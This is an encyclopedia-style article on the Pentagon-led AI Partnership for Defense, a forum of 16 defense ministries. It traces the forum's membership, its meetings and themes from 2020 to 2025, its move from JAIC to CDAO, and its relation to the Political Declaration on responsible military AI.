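# The AI Partnership for Defense under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office since 2022

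## What the Partnership was when the new office took it over

The AI Partnership for Defense is a recurring forum where the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) and the defense institutions of 15 allied and partner countries compare how they adopt artificial intelligence. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which opened in 2018 to spread AI through the US military, founded the forum in September 2020 and ran its first five meetings. In 2022 the Pentagon merged JAIC into the larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took over the Partnership.

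The idea for the Partnership grew out of smaller conversations. Stephanie Culberson, who ran JAIC's international work, told Defense News in early 2021 that the friendly ministries she dealt with kept running into the same problems: difficulty scaling AI projects, a lack of staff training, and institutional resistance to new technology. She thought they might as well work on these together. The meetings she described were informal by the standards of military diplomacy, with roundtables, short TED-style talks, and case studies of how a ministry handled a problem. CDAO later described much the same format.

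Members do not build AI systems together. Culberson wanted to make allied militaries "AI-ready", starting with basics such as storing data properly, and she thought a shared capability for pooling data might follow in a few years. Her colleague Mark Beall, JAIC's head of strategy and policy, was more ambitious. Breaking Defense's *13 nations meet on ethics for military AI* (2020) reports that his personal goal was a framework for sharing data and collaborating on "very powerful, detailed algorithms".

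The Partnership apparently does not bind its members. Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it "not a formally negotiated agreement" and considered that an advantage, because an informal forum can include countries that belong to no common alliance. The closest thing to a founding text is a joint statement from the first meeting, in which the participants committed to promote responsible use of AI, share practice on ethics, set up frameworks for cooperation and coordinate their public messaging. Neither JAIC's announcements nor the outside commentary on them mentions a treaty, a budget or a decision that members must carry out. JAIC and the host ministries presumably supplied the staff time, but they published no figure for it.

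Stanley-Lockman compares the Partnership with older institutions. NATO has a standing office that writes military standards. The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) took 450 personnel to an exercise in Australia in 2018 and tried out software meant to let one operator control 17 unmanned systems. The Partnership had done nothing of that kind by August 2021. Its members discussed interoperability (the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together) mostly as a matter of policy and process, and much less as a matter of moving data or technology between countries.

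### Responsible AI

Nearly every official text about the Partnership uses the phrase "Responsible AI," a Pentagon term of art. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, defines it as the department's approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI so as to put its ethical principles into practice and make the systems trustworthy. The Pentagon adopted those principles in February 2020, seven months before the Partnership first met. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed them and set six priority areas for carrying them out.

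Responsible AI was meant to speed adoption as well as impose restraint. The Pentagon reasoned that people hesitate to use systems they distrust, so careful testing and clear rules would lead them to adopt AI faster. That helps explain why a forum on adopting AI opened with two days on ethics. GAO notes that under a January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI now includes using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, so the term does not necessarily mean what it did in the Partnership's early announcements.

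### The members

The Partnership had sixteen member countries when CDAO took over. JAIC (2020) named twelve foreign delegations at the first meeting: the United Kingdom, France, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Estonia, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Israel. The United States brought the total to thirteen, though some early accounts give twelve because they leave out the host. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in May 2021, and JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021) lists all sixteen.

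Six of the Partnership's twelve foreign founders belonged to NATO, and Australia, Japan and South Korea had their own defense treaties with the United States. The other three, Israel, Finland and Sweden, had no mutual-defense pledge from the United States at the time.

How JAIC picked them is less clear. Breaking Defense reported that JAIC had been in touch with 40 to 50 friendly nations and that these responded most keenly to its approaches. JAIC also described them as the nations furthest along in developing AI, which is a different but compatible criterion. Culberson told Defense News that the members meant to agree on admission standards before admitting others. Three countries then joined within months, and JAIC announced them without explaining what standard they had met.

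*AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction* (Trabucco, 2020), a commentary published about three weeks after the launch, welcomed the forum but listed three main problems. One was the notable absence of Germany and the Netherlands, which both joined in the May 2021 expansion. The other two were harder to resolve. Members work under different laws, and more than half of the foreign founders were European, so European data rules could hinder data sharing; Trabucco thought special agreements might be necessary. She also found no strategy behind the forum beyond a set of shared values, and complained that the Pentagon had offered few details of how it would work.

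Accounts of the Partnership's purpose also differed. Trabucco saw it as an attempt to keep an American lead over China and Russia by offering other countries a more attractive partner. Beall denied this. "It's not about countering anybody," he told Breaking Defense, adding that JAIC would welcome responsible AI from competitors as well. But in its 2021 announcements, JAIC justified the work by citing "an era of great power competition", which is closer to Trabucco's reading.

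### The first five meetings

About 100 officials, some 20 of them American, met online on 15–16 September 2020 to discuss ethical principles and how to apply them. The second meeting, in January 2021, covered data readiness, and the third, on 26–27 May 2021, covered recruiting and training an AI workforce. The fourth, on 20–21 October 2021, covered governance, meaning the policies, standards and risk rules under which a ministry uses AI. Britain was the host, the first country other than the United States to take that role, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum* (2021). JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue* reports that Culberson credited the British team with the agenda, so Britain apparently shaped the content as well as running the event.

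The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan US panel chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report in March 2021. The chapter summary *AI and Warfare* urged the government to foster the Partnership as "a critical vehicle to further AI defense and security cooperation". CDAO later quoted the phrase as a description of the forum, but it comes from a list of recommendations to the government, alongside work with NATO and the Five Eyes. The Partnership had met only twice when the commission wrote it, so the phrase is better evidence of the commissioners' hopes than of the forum's achievements.

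Canada's Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces hosted the fifth meeting on 2–3 March 2022. The main public account is JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022), published on 22 March. The theme, "AI Partnerships", referred to the ties that governments form with companies and universities rather than to the Partnership itself.

Lieutenant General Michael Groen, JAIC's director, explained the choice by saying that private firms, academics and civil society were driving most of the progress in AI, so defense ministries needed "effective partnerships with innovators beyond traditional defense partners". By his argument, a ministry that buys only from its usual contractors would miss both the best researchers and the commercial products. Delegates told one another how they had set up public–private partnerships, brought in commercial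 technology, and tried to protect the companies and research it came from. They then worked through scenarios to identify problems in dealing with industry and academia, and possible solutions.

Those scenarios concerned how to work with companies and universities, according to JAIC's announcement, which does not mention using AI in combat. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility*, a 2022 commentary on military coalitions, presents the Partnership as having moved from high-level conversation to "discussions on AI-use scenarios", and treats this as progress toward testing particular uses of AI in exercises and wargames. However, military use cases had already been on the program of the first meeting. The commentary may draw on knowledge of the sessions that JAIC did not publish, but the announcement alone does not support its interpretation.

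Culberson said the relationships formed in the Partnership "are setting the course for AI adoption and readiness across our nations". That may be true, but JAIC gave no details that would let readers check it. It did not name any ministry that had changed a policy after hearing from another, attribute any approach to a particular country, or report how many people took part or whether they agreed on a text.

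JAIC's statements of purpose had also become more modest. In September 2020 it expected the forum to grow over the following year, with the goal of creating frameworks and tools for sharing data and developing technology cooperatively. The forum did grow, but by March 2022 JAIC was describing it as a means to strengthen responsible AI, improve interoperability and provide a "marketplace" for coordination, and no longer mentioned tools for sharing data. JAIC had, however, held meetings regularly. It had planned three a year, held three in 2021, and reached five in about eighteen months, a pace the forum did not keep after 2022.

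### From JAIC to CDAO

The fifth meeting was the last under JAIC's name, and by then JAIC already had a legal successor. Hicks had ordered the change in a memorandum of 8 December 2021, which created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, with a supporting office, from 1 February 2022. Federal News Network's *Pentagon to reshuffle leadership roles for AI, data, digital services* (2021) reports a senior official's explanation that the Pentagon had built its AI, data and digital units separately and each behaved "as if the others don't exist", so nobody coordinated their work or noticed overlaps and gaps.

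The units merged on different terms. CDAO absorbed JAIC entirely. The Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists that had prized its direct line to the secretary of defense, kept its identity but now reported through CDAO. The Chief Data Officer came under CDAO for day-to-day work but still reported through the Chief Information Officer, as a 2019 defense law required. Only the Chief Data Officer's supporting staff transferred outright. On 1 February 2022, Hicks added Advana as a fourth component. Advana, the Pentagon's platform for combining and analyzing its business data, had belonged to the comptroller, the department's finance chief (Department of Defense, *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, 2022).

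John Sherman led the new office as acting chief until the Pentagon found a permanent one. In late April it named Craig Martell, who had run machine learning at the ride-hailing company Lyft and had never worked at the Pentagon. CDAO declared itself fully operational on 1 June 2022, the deadline Hicks had set (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled*), although staff and money would not finish moving until October. Official sources therefore give different founding dates for CDAO, with 1 February in Hicks's memoranda and 1 June in the office's own anniversary release.

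Hicks gave CDAO the existing authorities of the units it absorbed and made it JAIC's successor, which is enough to explain how it came to run the Partnership. A second memorandum of 1 February, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), divided responsibility for dealing with foreign governments. CDAO would lead international engagement on AI readiness, the responsible use of data and the adoption of AI, which closely matches the Partnership's work. The Pentagon's policy office kept the lead in the bilateral and multilateral talks it already ran, and its acquisition office kept the lead on major technology sharing and joint programs with allies, with CDAO giving technical support. Neither memorandum names the Partnership. If Beall's hope of collaborating on algorithms had led to a formal program, CDAO would probably have had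 to hand the lead to the acquisition office.

The larger change was that the forum's new owner had more duties. JAIC existed to get the Pentagon to use AI, and a forum of defense ministries trying to do the same was a natural extension of that work. CDAO had to do the same job while also setting data policy, running a business-analytics platform and sending software teams into crises. The eight senior officials whose appointments Demarest listed in June 2022 had titles covering acquisition, policy, business platforms, algorithmic warfare, digital services, operations, technology and AI assurance. None had a title for international work, which presumably fell under policy.

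A year later, the office reviewed its achievements in the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office Celebrates First Year* (2023). It reported that Advana had grown from 40,000 registered users to more than 72,000, that a training pilot covered 1,500 employees, and that it was running a series of experiments to link military data across the services. It did not mention the Partnership. Omission from a press release aimed at an American audience is weak evidence of neglect, but it suggests that the Partnership ranked low among the things CDAO wanted to be known for.

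Hicks did not issue a permanent charter until November 2024. The Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024) cancels the 2018 memorandum that created JAIC and lists 41 responsibilities for its successor. One is to lead international engagement on AI readiness, data and responsible AI, now "in coordination with" the policy office. None mentions the Partnership or requires a meeting. As under the 2022 memoranda, whether the sixteen ministries met again therefore depended largely on CDAO's leaders.

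## The online meetings of 2022 to April 2024

The sixteen ministries continued to meet. CDAO called its June 2023 meeting the seventh and its April 2024 meeting the ninth, so unless it miscounted, the Partnership met four times in the two years after JAIC's fifth and last meeting in March 2022. All four meetings were online, since CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) describes the tenth, in October 2024, as the first in person. They were a little over six months apart on average, compared with about four and a half months for JAIC's five. CDAO published accounts of only the seventh and the ninth.

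### The seventh meeting: data quality

CDAO and Norway's defense ministry co-hosted the seventh meeting on 7–8 June 2023. Craig Martell, CDAO's chief, opened it with the Norwegian defense minister, Bjørn Arild Gram. Britain and Canada had hosted earlier meetings. Gram is the only foreign official CDAO names in either account.

The subject was high-quality data. Martell argued in CDAO's announcement that AI applications get most of the attention, but "high-quality data is a prerequisite for these technologies". A machine-learning model learns patterns from examples, so if the examples are wrong, out of date or unlike the conditions in which soldiers will use the model, its output will be unreliable, however good the software. Allies have an extra reason to care about data, because two forces that record the same thing in different ways cannot easily combine their records.

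Delegates compared national, international and commercial approaches. CDAO lists data ethics, data quality frameworks, data labeling, data fabric and data mesh among the topics, without explaining the last three.

Data labeling means attaching the right answer to each example, such as marking where a ship is in a photograph, so that a model can learn from it. The work is slow and mostly manual. In its first-year release, the Department of Defense reported that one CDAO project had labeled more than 12,800 images to train models that detect maritime targets from aircraft. By March 2024, CDAO was piloting a common labeling contract and tool for several AI projects, according to Martell's testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, *Statement for the Record* (2024).

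Data fabric and data mesh are two ways of handling data scattered across many systems. A data fabric is mainly a layer of software that catalogs and connects the separate stores, so that users can search them from one place without moving everything into a single database. A data mesh is mainly a division of labor in which whoever produces the data remains responsible for it and publishes it to common standards in a form others can use directly. For example, if an army and a navy keep spare-parts records in different formats, a central team could build a fabric that translates between them, or each service could publish clean records in an agreed format, as a mesh requires. An organization can do both, and people use the terms loosely. Martell's 2024 testimony mentions prototype "data mesh services" in CDAO's own work on linking military data, but CDAO did not report which approach any member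 of the Partnership preferred.

The theme matched what Martell had been telling American audiences for months. At a conference in San Antonio that December, he said CDAO had first thought its job was to produce modeling tools, but now believed its job was "to get the data right" and then provide good analytics (Defense News, 2022). He suspected that most people who asked for AI really wanted a dashboard showing "where their stuff is". CDAO made better data one of its five strategic initiatives for 2023, and its "hierarchy of needs" for AI starts with quality data (Defence Leaders, *Pentagon Official Lays Out DOD Vision for AI*). In testimony to a House oversight subcommittee three months after the meeting, Martell called quality data CDAO's "foundational priority" and described the teams it was sending to senior offices and military commands to improve it (Martell, 2023, *Statement for the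 Record*).

So Martell's office probably proposed the theme, though no source states this. JAIC had already devoted the forum's second meeting to data readiness. Norway also had its own reasons to be interested. Its defense ministry published an AI strategy in October 2023, according to nordics.info's *Military Artificial Intelligence in Norway*, and was presumably drafting it around the time of the meeting. Forsvarsdepartementet's *Strategi for kunstig intelligens for forsvarssektoren*, with a foreword by Gram, treats good, standardized and representative data as a basic condition for developing AI. Its first listed ambition is a data strategy or policy for the whole defense sector, and it argues that standardized collection and storage would help Norway work with NATO and close allies.

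The Norwegian strategy covers the Partnership in a short box in its chapter on responsible use, without mentioning that Norway had just co-hosted a meeting. The ministry presented the forum as a place for informed dialogue on ethically responsible military AI. The strategy's section on international cooperation gives priority to allies and NATO, includes EU measures and Nordic defense cooperation, and does not name the Partnership. Norway apparently valued the forum more for discussing principles than for technical work on data, even though the meeting it co-hosted was about data.

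CDAO wrote that partners "began to address barriers and identify solutions", but did not name any. John Turner, its acting deputy chief for policy, said he hoped the Partnership would contribute to "a strong coalition of interoperable forces" while letting members adopt solutions suited to their own circumstances. Those aims are in tension, since forces that want to exchange data have to make some of the same choices. Nothing in CDAO's account suggests that the members tried to agree on a common data standard.

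### The ninth meeting: acquisition and partnerships

Radha Plumb replaced Martell as CDAO in April 2024. Breaking Defense's *Radha Plumb named new Pentagon CDAO as Martell exits in April* gave 8 April as the handover date, while CDAO's biography of Plumb gives 9 April as the day she took office. Within two days of taking office, she opened the ninth meeting, held on 10–11 April.

The theme was acquisition and partnerships. The Pentagon uses "acquisition" to mean deciding what to buy, contracting for it and getting it into use. Plumb's previous post was deputy under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, but the match is probably a coincidence, since CDAO could hardly have chosen a theme and prepared a program for sixteen ministries in a day or two. The planning almost certainly dates from Martell's time.

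CDAO (2024) said the purpose was to find approaches that bring in "critical AI talent and cutting-edge technologies". This partly overlapped with the fifth meeting, where delegates had discussed working with companies and universities. The format again consisted of presentations, case studies and roundtables. CDAO gave even less detail than it had about the seventh meeting, naming no individual topics, foreign speakers or co-host.

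In his testimony less than three weeks before the meeting, Martell had described the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, which CDAO opened in 2023 to match government buyers with companies that do not usually sell to the military. Companies submit videos about their products, and buyers can choose from those that CDAO judges "awardable". CDAO had received 419 submissions and judged 119 awardable, and 13 contracts had been awarded. These figures, including the small number of contracts, would have been useful to a ministry considering a similar marketplace, but it is unknown whether anyone presented them at the meeting.

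Plumb told the delegates that the Partnership was "a critical forum to advance our shared interests and collectively problem-solve". Hicks had used the same words, from "advance" onward, to praise the forum in JAIC's announcement of the fifth meeting. Staff presumably supplied the wording, so it is little evidence of what Plumb herself thought of the Partnership in her first week.

Margie Palmieri, the principal deputy chief, closed the meeting. She had already been deputy in 2022, when she appeared before the U.S. House of Representatives beside John Sherman, the interim chief. Palmieri said, without giving an example, that comparing experiences helped members understand good practice better and make faster progress.

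### The sixth and eighth meetings

The sixth meeting took place between 3 March 2022 and 7 June 2023, and the eighth between 8 June 2023 and 10 April 2024. Their exact dates, hosts and themes are unknown. CDAO's blog has posts on the fifth, seventh, ninth, tenth and eleventh meetings, but none on these two. A partner ministry may have published its own account, as Britain did for the fourth meeting, but none has been found.

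The eighth meeting may have dealt with command and control, the way commanders receive information and direct their forces, but the only clue is a change in CDAO's list of the forum's subjects. In its account of the seventh meeting, CDAO gave AI ethics, data readiness, AI partnerships and human capital as examples, each of which had been the theme of a JAIC meeting. About eight months later, in its account of the ninth, it gave much the same list but added command and control, which no meeting with a known theme had covered.

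The eighth meeting may have been devoted to command and control. The timing would fit, because CDAO had recently set up a team for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect data across its services and with allies, and the Pentagon declared a first usable version ready at the end of 2023. This is still a guess, because CDAO offered its two lists as examples and left governance, the theme of the fourth meeting, out of both. Delegates could also have discussed command and control at a meeting devoted to something else. There is no similar clue to the theme of the sixth meeting.

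### How CDAO publicized the forum

JAIC had announced its meetings promptly. In CDAO's archived news list, the item on the first meeting is dated the day the meeting ended, the items on the third and fifth are dated the day after, and the item on the fourth is dated five days after. CDAO posted its account of the seventh meeting on its blog on 17 August 2023, ten weeks after the event. The news list runs to July 2024 but includes none of the meetings held after JAIC's time. It does include an item on CDAO's latest experiment in linking military data, dated 16 June 2023, barely a week after the meeting with Norway.

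CDAO's first-year release also appeared that June and didn't mention the Partnership, although it had a section on improving data quality. CDAO may have needed time to clear its text with Norway or the other members. But JAIC had dealt with the same sixteen countries and published within days, so it seems at least as plausible that the Partnership was a lower priority for CDAO.

The rebuilt CDAO website gives the wrong date for the post on the ninth meeting (CDAO, 2024). It dates the post 4 April, but the post describes the meeting, held six days later, in the past tense and quotes Plumb as chief, an office Plumb had not yet taken. The original file name suggests 24 April, so somebody may have dropped a digit. The rebuilt site also dates JAIC's announcement of the fifth meeting 22 March 2022, but the older news list gives 4 March, the day after the meeting, which is probably right. The August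 2023 date is more certain because it matches the original file name.

Martell mentioned the Partnership to Congress once, in his September 2023 testimony. He named it first, before NATO and the United Nations, among the channels through which the Pentagon worked on international norms for Responsible AI. His much longer testimony of March 2024 does not mention it.

### Work with individual countries

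CDAO also met some members separately. Between 20 and 25 August 2023, Martell and his international affairs team visited Singapore, South Korea and Japan, all of which belong to the Partnership. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s digital and AI chief works to deepen U.S. tech ties* reports that he met Singapore's chief defense scientist and several senior officials, attended a "Defense Data AI Cooperation Meeting" in South Korea, and saw the Japanese defense ministry's chief information officer. They discussed Responsible AI, data management, organizational culture and talent, topics that would also have suited a Partnership meeting.

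A CDAO spokesperson called these "high-level introductory meetings", a slightly surprising description for countries that had attended the same forum for two or three years. It suggests that the online sessions had given Martell little direct contact with his counterparts. The two sides signed nothing, and the spokesperson confirmed no next steps. The spokesperson said they had discussed strengthening ties "bilaterally and multilaterally", which could refer equally to the Partnership or to three-way cooperation with Japan and South Korea, whose leaders had met President Biden at Camp David the week before.

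In a follow-up with Singapore on 15 July 2024, Plumb and Brigadier-General Yew Chee Leung, deputy secretary for technology at Singapore's defense ministry, signed a statement of intent on data, analytics and AI. Its main areas were quality data, responsible development and use of AI, and talent management, according to the Pentagon release redistributed by PublicNow (2024). The two ministries would discuss approaches and exchange best practices, much as they already did in the Partnership. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin expected the statement to strengthen interoperability, according to *U.S., Singapore Cooperate on Data Analytics, Artificial Intelligence* (Vergun, 2024). INDOPACOM, the US military command for the region, reports that officials from both countries later discussed how to carry it out.

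None of these sources links the visits or the statement to the Partnership. The Singaporean defense ministry's release, *Singapore and the US Reaffirm Excellent and Long-standing Bilateral Defence Relations* (MINDEF, 2024), traces the statement to defense agreements between the two countries from 2005 and 2015. In *Remarks By Minister For Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2025), Ng, then Singapore's defense minister, listed the statement among Singapore's links with close partners on military AI. He listed the Partnership separately, among the international initiatives on responsible use that Singapore supports. The Partnership may have helped prepare for the statement, since its members had already discussed all three of the statement's main areas. But those were CDAO's standard subjects, and it would probably have raised them with Singapore anyway.

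CDAO's most technical work with allies also took place outside the Partnership. In March 2024, Martell testified about quarterly experiments with the Five Eyes countries. The series had used live data and operational networks the year before. Only three of the Partnership's fifteen foreign members, Australia, Britain and Canada, belong to the Five Eyes.

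## The first meeting in person, October 2024

The Partnership met in person for the first time on 28 October 2024, at a hotel in Reston, Virginia, outside Washington. It was the tenth meeting, and CDAO made it the opening day of its Responsible AI in Defense Forum, a three-day event for invited guests. The theme was putting Responsible AI into practice. CDAO wrote that the gathering followed three years of virtual meetings, though the first was held four years earlier.

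The program consisted of panels, tabletop exercises and networking sessions. CDAO did not publish the exercise scenarios or name the panelists or foreign delegates. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented situation and decide what they would do as an organizer adds complications, without moving troops or needing working software. In a hypothetical example, the organizer might announce that an allied image-recognition model has started to mistake ambulances for military trucks during a combined operation. The delegates would have to settle who may switch it off, whom they must tell, and what evidence would justify switching it on again. They might discover that two ministries each thought the other had the authority to stop it, which a slide presentation would be unlikely to reveal.

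A wider audience gathered the next day. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) describes guests from government, industry and academia, including some from NATO and Indo-Pacific countries. They discussed generative AI and the Pentagon's approach to autonomous systems, and saw a demonstration of its Responsible AI toolkit. Paul Robards, the Australian Defence Department's chief data integration officer, spoke at the event. Australia belongs to the Partnership, but it is unknown whether he attended its meeting the day before. The larger event may be why CDAO met its partners in person, since three days of sessions would justify a long flight better than one.

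### Plumb's speech

Radha Plumb, then CDAO's chief, opened the meeting with a speech that is the fullest public statement about the Partnership from this period. CDAO probably published the text about two weeks after the meeting, because a CDAO image that apparently accompanied it, *Partnership for Defense Remarks*, has an identifier dated 13 November.

Plumb said that Responsible AI had been the backbone of the Partnership's work, and argued that moving fast and acting responsibly do not conflict. She asked the members to build processes that let them adopt AI rapidly and responsibly, and to widen the community. She closed with questions about the forum's next phase.

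Plumb had explained the practical side of her argument about speed that July at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024), she says that CDAO writes policies on Responsible AI and also turns them into tools that teams can use to check a particular application. It was also building what she called "AI scaffolding", meaning labeled data, computing power and testing facilities, and had begun with autonomous systems. Programs could use this scaffolding instead of building their own, and the test results would come out in a form that the Pentagon's independent testers could use. By taking one application through the whole process, CDAO would also learn how to handle the next one faster.

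This argument is good when applied to an organization that fields many AI systems over several years, but weaker when applied to a single system. Testing takes time even when the facilities are ready, and a commander who wants a new tool next week may have to choose between an untested tool and a late one. Hicks made the same case in recorded remarks played at the forum on 29 October. "It has to be both," she said, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use* (2024). Her remark sets a requirement but does not show how a program should meet it when time is short.

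Scaffolding is also expensive. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Plumb at CSIS, said the Pentagon's 2025 budget request included $150 million for scaffolding and $198 million for related foundations. A small member such as Estonia would presumably need something cheaper. Hicks said that allies and partners were already using some of the Pentagon's guidelines and toolkits, which could spare them part of the work, but she did not name the countries or the tools.

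Plumb spoke eight days before the US presidential election, which she acknowledged. President Biden was not running, so the Pentagon would probably have new leaders whoever won, and they would decide whether to act on her requests. She also referred to the administration's new National Security Memorandum on AI. Sullivan (2024) had presented it four days before the meeting in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence*, and a new president could rescind it. This uncertainty may be why Plumb ended with questions about the next phase rather than a plan. CDAO did not publish any answers from the delegates.

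### Was Responsible AI the backbone?

The themes of the earlier meetings only partly support Plumb's claim. Seven of the nine are known. The first meeting was about ethical principles and the fourth was about governance, which is close to the same subject. The other five were about data (twice), recruiting and training, ties with companies and universities, and acquisition. CDAO listed Responsible AI as only one of five examples of what members discussed at the ninth meeting. Unless the sixth or eighth meeting focused on it, the October 2024 meeting was the first in three years with Responsible AI or anything close to it as the main theme.

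The way people described the forum supports the claim better. CSET's 2021 study *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* found that JAIC was using Responsible AI as its framework for working with allies as well as inside the Pentagon. That year, in JAIC's announcement of the third meeting, Culberson said that interoperability needed "a shared ethical framework to drive responsible AI". Norway's defense ministry and Singapore's defense minister later presented the Partnership as a forum on responsible use.

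JAIC had also used the word "backbone", but for the partners. Its 2021 announcements of the third and fourth meetings predicted that a strong coalition of partners would be the backbone "for interoperability and responsible use of AI". By 2024, Responsible AI was described as the backbone of the partnership, though CDAO probably didn't give the reversal much thought.

Plumb's claim therefore fairly describes the forum's common language, but it overstates how much of the agenda was about Responsible AI. The claim is also hard to disprove, because the Pentagon defines Responsible AI so broadly that a session on data labeling or writing contracts can count.

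### The Political Declaration

Hicks announced at the forum that almost 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a two-page text that the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration is separate from the Partnership, though the two share much of their vocabulary and some of their members.

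The Declaration sets out ten measures. Among other things, states should review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee systems whose failure could do great harm, and take steps to reduce unintended bias. They should give each system a clearly defined use and test it rigorously for that use throughout its life. They should train its users to understand its limits, so that users do not simply accept its recommendations. States should also be able to detect and respond to unintended behavior, for example by switching the system off.

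In their commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) stress that the declaration is not legally binding and adds no obligations under international law. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, had helped develop the declaration. Steene and Jenks also explain that it covers far more than weapons. Payroll programs and software that screens candidates for promotion both count as military AI capabilities.

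Support for the Declaration was limited at first. In the SIPRI Yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Palayer and Bruun (2025) report that the United States revised the text to attract more countries. One of the main changes dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command and control, which some governments had read as legitimizing nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks count 32 endorsing states on 1 November 2023, and Palayer and Bruun count 58 at the end of 2024.

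A state could endorse the Declaration without an advanced AI program or close military ties to Washington. DefenseScoop names Panama and Ethiopia among the later endorsers. JAIC, by contrast, had picked the Partnership's members partly because they were ahead in developing AI. Israel joined the Partnership in 2020 but was among the later countries to endorse the Declaration, so the Partnership's members evidently did not all endorse it right away.

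The Declaration also led to practical work that overlapped with the Partnership's. Delegates from 60 countries met near Washington in March 2024 and chose Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal to lead a year of further work with the United States, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). Of those four, only Canada belongs to the Partnership. The endorsing states formed three working groups, one on testing and safeguards, one on training and documentation for the people who use AI, and one on legal review and supervision by senior officials. Palayer and Bruun write that the groups were meant to hold technical exchanges and share best practices, as the Partnership did, and to develop technical standards.

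The United States thus had two forums for discussing much the same practices, the Declaration and the Partnership. The Declaration could spread a norm, because each new endorsement made it a little harder for other militaries to say that nobody follows such rules. However, almost 60 governments had to accept its language, and much of the text leaves the details to each state. The Partnership could do little to set a worldwide norm, but its sixteen ministries already buy and use AI and can compare contracts, staffing and failed projects, which would be difficult with sixty. It also covered a broader range of subjects, including shortages of programmers, which the Declaration does little to address.

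The Declaration's process did not continue after the change of administration in 2025. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (February 2026) reports that it stopped after one plenary meeting and the creation of the working groups. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn suggest that other countries could take over some of the training and assistance "previously done" under it. The Partnership held at least one more meeting, in June 2025. Its informality may have helped it continue. In October 2025 the new administration voted against a UN resolution on military AI, arguing that it could lead to a "global governance regime". A closed discussion among sixteen ministries, with no rules, would be a less obvious target for that complaint.

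### Candor and public knowledge

The press covered the forum but not the Partnership. DefenseScoop's report of 29 October, the day after the Partnership met, concentrates on the Declaration and Hicks's remarks. Neither it nor the Pentagon's own news story names the Partnership. In 2020, Breaking Defense devoted a whole article to the first meeting and interviewed one of its organizers, who called it "historic". The timing in Reston may explain some of the difference. A tenth meeting is also less newsworthy than a first, and there was no agreement to report.

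CDAO announced no joint document, no new member and no commitment by any government, whereas the partnership's first meeting had produced a joint statement. In its post, CDAO said only that it looked forward to meeting in person again, without giving a date. Plumb's call to widen the community had no visible result, since CDAO (2025) still counted sixteen institutions the following June.

CDAO presented the lack of publicity as an advantage, crediting the "confidential setting" with encouraging candid discussion. This is plausible, because officials are more likely to admit that a model failed its tests, or that a supplier refused to hand over data, if newspapers, parliaments and rival militaries will not find out. Failures are often the most useful thing ministries can tell one another, since public case studies tend to leave them out. Meeting in person probably helped too, particularly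 for officials who had known each other only on a screen. But the only evidence that people spoke candidly comes from CDAO, which organized the event.

Legislators in the sixteen countries cannot tell whether the trip changed anything at home, and ministries outside the group cannot learn from the mistakes that members described to one another. Readers also cannot check whether the exercises in Reston led anyone to write a better testing rule.

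The Declaration was more open than the Partnership, at least on paper. Its endorsers promise to publicize their commitment and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. The day after the Partnership met behind closed doors, the Declaration was the subject of a side event at the United Nations, and UN Web TV still offers a recording of more than an hour, titled *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. But each government decides what information is appropriate, and outsiders get no right to inspect anything. Steene and Jenks point out that the measure on transparency requires only that a state's own defense personnel be able to audit its systems.

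CDAO could have published more without giving up the confidentiality it valued. It had listed the topics of the seventh meeting in some detail, and it could have done the same for the tenth, or described one of the exercises without attributing any answer to a country. Such a summary would also have served Plumb's second request, since a ministry considering joining would want to know what the members do. Admitting more countries would be harder to reconcile with candor, because the members would have to trust each new delegation with knowledge of their failures.

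## The June 2025 meeting and the silence since

CDAO hosted the Partnership's eleventh meeting on 25 June 2025, eight months after Reston. It was the group's first known meeting under the second Trump administration, and Douglas Matty, CDAO's new chief, opened it. The theme was "AI Use Cases: From Identification to Impact".

A use case is a specific task for which an organization uses AI, such as spotting vehicles in aerial images. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had 378 of its own by February 2026. Identifying use cases is usually easier than getting results from them. Suppose an air force wants to predict which helicopter parts will fail. It can choose the problem in a week and test a prototype at one base within months. Many trials end before the work needed for any lasting benefit is done, which here means connecting the software to every base's maintenance records, training the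 mechanics, finding a permanent budget, and checking whether the helicopters spend fewer days on the ground.

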